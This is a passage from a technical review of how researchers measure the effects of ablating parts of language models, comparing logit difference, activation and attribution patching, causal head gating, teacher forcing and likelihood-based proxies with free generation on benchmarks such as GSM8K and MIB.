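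If the intact model gets 80% on maths and 99% on the trivia control, the same damage to both abilities will look like a selective loss of maths. To reduce this problem, a researcher can choose trivia questions that the intact model gets right about as often as the maths problems, then remove random heads or layers to check that the two scores fall by similar amounts.

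## Likelihood scores and single-token tests as alternatives

Researchers who study how language models compute their answers often give the model a short prompt and compare the probabilities it assigns to two possible next tokens, instead of scoring written solutions or multiple-choice answers. They use this comparison to find circuits, small sets of connected attention heads and MLPs that carry out a task. Other researchers measure the probability the model assigns to a complete reference answer. Both methods avoid some faults of written and multiple-choice tests, but neither shows directly what an ablated model would write.

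### Logit difference

A common task in circuit research is to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John left the shop, John handed the bag to". The next word should be "Mary". Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The logit difference compares the right name with the wrong one:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

"Mary" is e^LD times as likely as "John", so the two names are equally likely when LD is 0, and "Mary" is about 148 times as likely when LD is 5.

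Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both help the model choose "Mary", and their effects add up. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes them.

| Heads removed | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Right name ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 11 | 5 | yes |
| A | 13 | 12 | 1 | yes |
| B | 15 | 12 | 3 | yes |
| A and B | 12 | 13 | −1 | no |

Removing A cuts the logit difference by 80%, but accuracy stays at 100%. A researcher who removed one head at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither head matters. If A were already missing, B would seem to be the only head that matters, because removing it changes the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about both mistakes and recommends continuous measures for exploring a model.

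A continuous measure also helps when other heads compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss. If that happened with head A, removing it would lower the logit difference only from 5 to 3.8. This drop of 1.2 would be measurable even though accuracy would not change.

### Measuring on paired prompts

Circuit researchers usually measure logit difference on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In the example, the second prompt could end "Mary handed the bag to", which makes "John" the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out activation patching, the method that Lieberum and colleagues used on Chinchilla, in three runs:

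1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the changed prompt.
3. Run it on the changed prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved value from the first run.

The effect of the component is the share of the original logit difference that it restores:

effect = (LD in run 3 − LD in run 2)/(LD in run 1 − LD in run 2)

If the three runs give 5, −5 and 1, the component restores 6 of the 10 points, or 60%.

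A researcher can test whether the model needs a component by copying its output in the other direction, from the changed prompt into the original one. This ablation is more selective than setting the output to zero, because the component keeps everything the prompts share, such as the information that a name comes next, and loses only the information about which name is right. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this method to zero or mean ablation in most situations.

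The choice of measure can change which components seem important. Earlier research had found two heads in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, that push it away from the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the changed prompt with unrelated ones, the original right answer had a probability of only 0.0005. Copying in either head could hardly lower that further, so a test based on probability missed both, but logit difference could still detect them.

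Zhang and Nanda also copied the outputs of MLPs in GPT-2 XL while the model completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would therefore have reported that factual recall was much more concentrated at the last subject token.

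Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference partly because components that raise the logits of all names equally don't affect it. For example, a head that makes names more likely in general, without favoring one, adds the same amount to the logits of both names being compared, so its effect cancels.

But a component can also change the logit difference merely by breaking the model. In the example with runs of 5 and −5, suppose the copied value damages the model so badly that it gives both names the same logit. The logit difference rises from −5 to 0, and by the formula, the component has restored half of the original behaviour. In an ordinary ablation, the same damage would look like a loss of the ability to identify the right person. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two names' logits separately, which would show whether the right name's logit had risen or only the wrong name's had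 fallen.

Logit difference is still the usual measure in this field. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls it the canonical statistic for circuit analysis of this kind, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that it reflects the success of an intervention better than the share of answers that change does. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports both the drop in accuracy and the change in logits, which makes disagreements between the two measures easier to notice.

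### Why one token is often enough

Generating written answers is too slow for many circuit searches. Testing each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts takes about 102,400 runs of the model if each answer is one token. With written solutions of 150 tokens, the same search would take about 15 million runs.

Logit difference also allows a much faster approximation called attribution patching. If *a* is a component's output on the original prompt and *a*′ is its output on the changed one, then

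estimated effect = (*a* − *a*′) · ∂LD/∂*a*

The derivative measures how much the logit difference responds to a small change in the component's output. One backward pass gives this derivative for every component. Accuracy can't replace logit difference here, because a very small change in a logit almost never changes the answer, so the derivative of accuracy is nearly always zero.

The approximation can be poor, since a large change may not have the effect that a small one predicts. *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues for comparing interpretability methods, measures how far circuits of different sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. On the task of choosing the right name, attribution patching scored 0.15 for a small Qwen model, while randomly chosen circuits scored 0.72. Averaging the derivative over several points between the two prompts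 improved the score to 0.02.

Exact patching scored only 0.49 on the same test. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together, a problem the faster methods share.

A single-token test also measures the effect of an ablation at one position in the text. An ablated head can affect every token of a written solution, so a wrong final answer doesn't show where the damage occurred. With a one-token answer, a researcher can change the head's output only at the second mention of "John" and measure the result at the end of the prompt.

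Single-token tests only work when the answer fits in one token or its first token can stand for the whole. *Beyond Patching* uses the first token for country names that are several tokens long. If a model's vocabulary splits "United States" and "United Kingdom" so that both begin with "United", the logit difference between them is zero regardless of which country the model would name. Mueller and colleagues use only names that are a single token in all their models. They left two models out of the circuit comparison for arithmetic because those models split numbers into digits.

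### Multiple-choice questions in circuit research

Two of the four tasks in *MIB*'s circuit comparison, ARC and an enlarged set of questions like those in Colors, are multiple-choice. Mueller and colleagues chose them because multiple choice is a common format for evaluating models, but few interpretability researchers had studied it. Researchers had already studied the other two tasks, choosing the right name and two-digit arithmetic, extensively, and methods tuned on familiar tasks may not work elsewhere.

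They judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing))/(*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the logit difference, and *m*(nothing) is its value with every component ablated. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 75%. Subtracting *m*(nothing) corrects for the baseline, just as subtracting the score expected from guessing does on a multiple-choice test.

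What the circuit represents depends on how the two prompts differ. For ARC, Mueller and colleagues changed the positions or labels of the options but not the science in the question. A component that recalls the relevant science therefore does much the same thing on both prompts, and patching it may have little effect. These circuits can show how a model matches an answer to its letter, but they are poor evidence about where it stores scientific knowledge.

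*MIB* also shows that, even before an ablation, a model can rank the right answer above the wrong one (a positive logit difference) without being likely to write it. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but it wrote the right name only 71% of the time when it could choose any token. On the questions about colours, GPT-2 small chose the right letter 30% of the time when limited to the four options, but only 6% of the time when it could choose any token.

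Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide differences in how the model handles the examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that most methods return one circuit per dataset and never check for such differences. Assuming there are none is reasonable for hundreds of sentences about Mary and John, but less so for a varied set of science questions.

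### Scoring a complete solution with teacher forcing

Teacher forcing, the method used in answer-text scoring, can also score a complete solution. The program compares the model's prediction at each position with the next token of a reference solution. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, no prediction depends on a token the model generated earlier.

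In one GSM8K problem, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution might read "16 − 7 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18". If an ablated model writing freely wrongly predicted 8 after "16 − 7 =", it would go on to calculate 8 × 2 and answer 16. Under teacher forcing, the program supplies the correct 9, and the model can still get credit for multiplying it by 2.

A model can be tested on how well it predicts each token of a reference solution, given the correct tokens before it, so that one error doesn't spoil the rest. This also removes the chance floor that comes from a list of options, and the model can't fail by rambling or putting its answer in the wrong format. If the score is the log-probability of each token, it can also show a gradual loss of ability.

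But predictable words create a new floor. Suppose a solution has 60 tokens, and only eight are results of calculations. A model that gets only those eight wrong would still match 87% of the tokens. Averaging log-probabilities has a similar problem. If the ablation lowers the probability of each result from 90% to 10%, the geometric mean probability per token falls by only about a quarter. Scoring just the calculated numbers would show the damage more clearly.

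The reference solution is also only one way to solve the problem. A model that would add up the money from each egg separately may give a low probability to "9 × 2", even though its method works.

Teacher forcing cannot show how a model's own mistakes affect its later output, because the reference solution contains no errors. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors made later ones more likely. Teacher forcing also cannot show that a model never reaches a stopping point, as often happened with the pruned models in *To Reason but Not to Stop*.

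### Ranking heads by the text they help predict

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses next-token prediction to estimate the role of every attention head at once. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the head and 1 leaves it unchanged. It then adjusts the gates, but not the model's weights, to make the answers in a dataset as probable as possible.

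A gate near 1 could mean that the head is useful, or that changing it makes no difference. To separate these cases, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, with a slight push towards 1 the first time and towards 0 the second. If a gate stays high both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays low both times, the head interferes. If it follows the push, the head is irrelevant.

Nam and colleagues' method needs no paired prompts, so it works on any dataset with reference answers, including worked maths solutions. They explain that two problems from a maths benchmark may have so little in common that no single template fits both. The method fits only one number per head, which takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

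They applied it to four Llama models and three tasks. On average, 52.6% of the heads helped with maths, compared with 25.6% for syntax and 27.4% for common-sense questions. Bair and colleagues found that removing five heads destroys much of a model's ability to do maths. Both results can hold because the methods measure different things. Many heads may make a worked solution slightly more probable, while only a few are so important that the model gets the wrong answer without them. Nam and colleagues note that their maths solutions require English and mathematical typesetting as well as reasoning, so some of the heads may help with the English or typesetting.

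The fitted gates varied between runs. Across all tasks and models, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one of ten runs, but far fewer did so in every run. Different sets of heads may therefore be enough for the same task, so one run can't establish that a particular head is necessary.

Another experiment by Nam and colleagues shows why likelihood-based results should be checked against actual answers. They fitted gates meant to stop a model from learning a task from examples while still letting it follow instructions, then tested them on a task not used in the fitting. When the model turned singular words into plurals, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to zero, as intended, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The opposite set of gates worked much better, reducing accuracy with instructions to zero and accuracy with examples only to 92%. The unwanted loss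 may come from the change of task rather than from using likelihood, but researchers would have missed it without testing the answers.

### When edited models write freely

Research on model editing directly compares teacher forcing with free generation. An editing method changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a question, usually to correct a mistake. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that published tests reported success rates of about 96%. When they applied six methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong and graded the edited model as an ordinary question-answering system, the average success rate was 38.5%.

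Teacher forcing caused only part of this gap, because the two evaluations differed in four ways. Yang and colleagues tested each difference separately on Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 questions and five editing methods. Averaged over the five methods, the success rate falls as each condition changes in turn.

| Change to the test | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original test: question alone, teacher forcing, token-by-token marks | 97.1% |
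| Add instructions to the question | 80.5% |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 61.3% |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 54.5% |
| Let the answer run until the model stops | 34.4% |

Free generation lowered the average by 19 points here, but would have lowered it by only four without the added instructions. The original test cut every answer off at the length of the reference, which hid anything the model wrote after that point. Letting the answers continue lowered scores by 20 points with the instructions and 61 without them.

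Some edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Such errors are serious in a question-answering system, but they don't show that the model lacks the fact. A researcher studying factual recall might do better to let the model write freely and grade only its first answer.

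The gap could be smaller after an ablation than after an edit. Many editing methods adjust the model specifically to make the reference answer more probable, so testing that probability overstates their success. Removing a layer does not optimize for that probability. The concern applies more directly to methods such as causal head gating, which also choose their changes by likelihood.

### Cheaper versions of generative tests

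Likelihood tests might still replace generative ones if the two sets of scores rose and fell together. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) examined this in eight open models with one to seven billion parameters, using checkpoints from several points in training. They converted four generative benchmarks into multiple-choice tests scored by answer text, with wrong options taken from other questions or written to be plausible. In a simpler version, they measured only the likelihood of the correct answer.

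The table shows the correlation between each version's score and the generative score as a model trained, averaged over the models. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and a negative value means the scores tended to move in opposite directions.

| Generative benchmark | Correlation with multiple choice | Correlation with likelihood of the right answer | Time saved by multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
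| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.81 | 2 times faster |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | −0.58 | 13 times faster |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.87 | 0.19 | 6 times faster |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.86 | −0.19 | 131 times faster |

The multiple-choice versions ranked the models in a similar order to the generative tests, although there were too few models to compare the rankings precisely. Across all the converted tests, the multiple-choice versions were more than 35 times faster on average.

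The likelihood of the right answer was useful only for GSM8K, and only when the reference included the working. When the reference gave only the final number, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.13. On TriviaQA, models got better at writing the answers while giving the reference answers less probability. Hangya and colleagues don't explain this, but the models may have shifted probability toward another wording, such as a full sentence. If a change lowered the probability of every short answer, its effect would largely cancel in a test that compares right and wrong options, such as a logit difference.

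Scores on two tests can be fairly highly correlated and still rise at different times. On GSM8K, multiple-choice scores rose early in training and then slowed, while generative scores rose sharply later. Hangya and colleagues suggest still running generative tests occasionally and using the tests that need less compute to estimate the generative scores in between. When they made these estimates using the three previous checkpoints, the average error for the multiple-choice versions was at most 5.4 points.

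### Why the substitutes may fail after an ablation

Scores on different tests rise together during training partly because training improves many abilities. A model gets better at recognising answers, matching them to letters and writing them out, so any one of these skills can predict the others. An ablation may damage one skill but not the others, and then a test that takes less compute no longer reliably predicts the score on a generative benchmark.

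Hangya and colleagues found that ordinary MMLU scores followed TriviaQA scores closely during training, with a correlation of 0.85. But MMLU can be a misleading low-compute substitute for other generative tests when parts of a model are removed. Removing the attention head L1H31 from Llama-3.1-8B nearly eliminated the GSM8K score and left MMLU almost unchanged, so a formula fitted to intact models to estimate GSM8K from MMLU would have predicted almost no loss. When L0H14 was removed from the 3B model, such a formula would have overstated the loss. MMLU and GSM8K contain different questions, but Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they scored the same MMLU questions by likelihood and by generation.

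To trust a substitute in an ablation study, a researcher has to compare it with written answers on ablated models. The comparison should include ablations that hardly changed the substitute's score, because testing only those that clearly changed it would miss a head like L1H31. If a researcher picks 20 of the ablations that hardly changed the score at random and finds no loss in written answers, up to about 14% of the remaining ones could still cause a loss, at 95% confidence.

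### Matching the measure to the question

Logit difference on paired prompts works best for tracing a computation when the researcher can specify its input and answer precisely. For example, to study how a model carries a name to the end of a sentence, the researcher can use prompts that differ only in that name. If the model had to write a story about Mary and John instead, it could fail in many ways unrelated to the question. The researcher should still check the two logits separately and report how often the model would write the correct name.

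Likelihood is also useful for choosing which components to test further. At the speed Nepal and colleagues reported, testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B one by one on a generative benchmark would take five to fifteen days on one graphics processor. Attribution patching or causal head gating can produce a shortlist much sooner. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later results on *MIB*, in which it helped to combine several methods and filter out components with unstable effects. Such a shortlist can still miss a head that matters only when the model writes at length.

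To claim that a model has lost the ability to solve maths problems or recall facts, a researcher needs to test whether it can produce the answers without help. The first-token test that Shrestha and colleagues used can check this for very short sums without a long reply, but for problems like those in GSM8K, the model has to write its own solution. Teacher forcing can then help explain a failure. If an ablated model cannot finish a solution but still predicts each result correctly when given the earlier steps, it can still do the individual calculations, and the ablation has damaged something else the solution requires.
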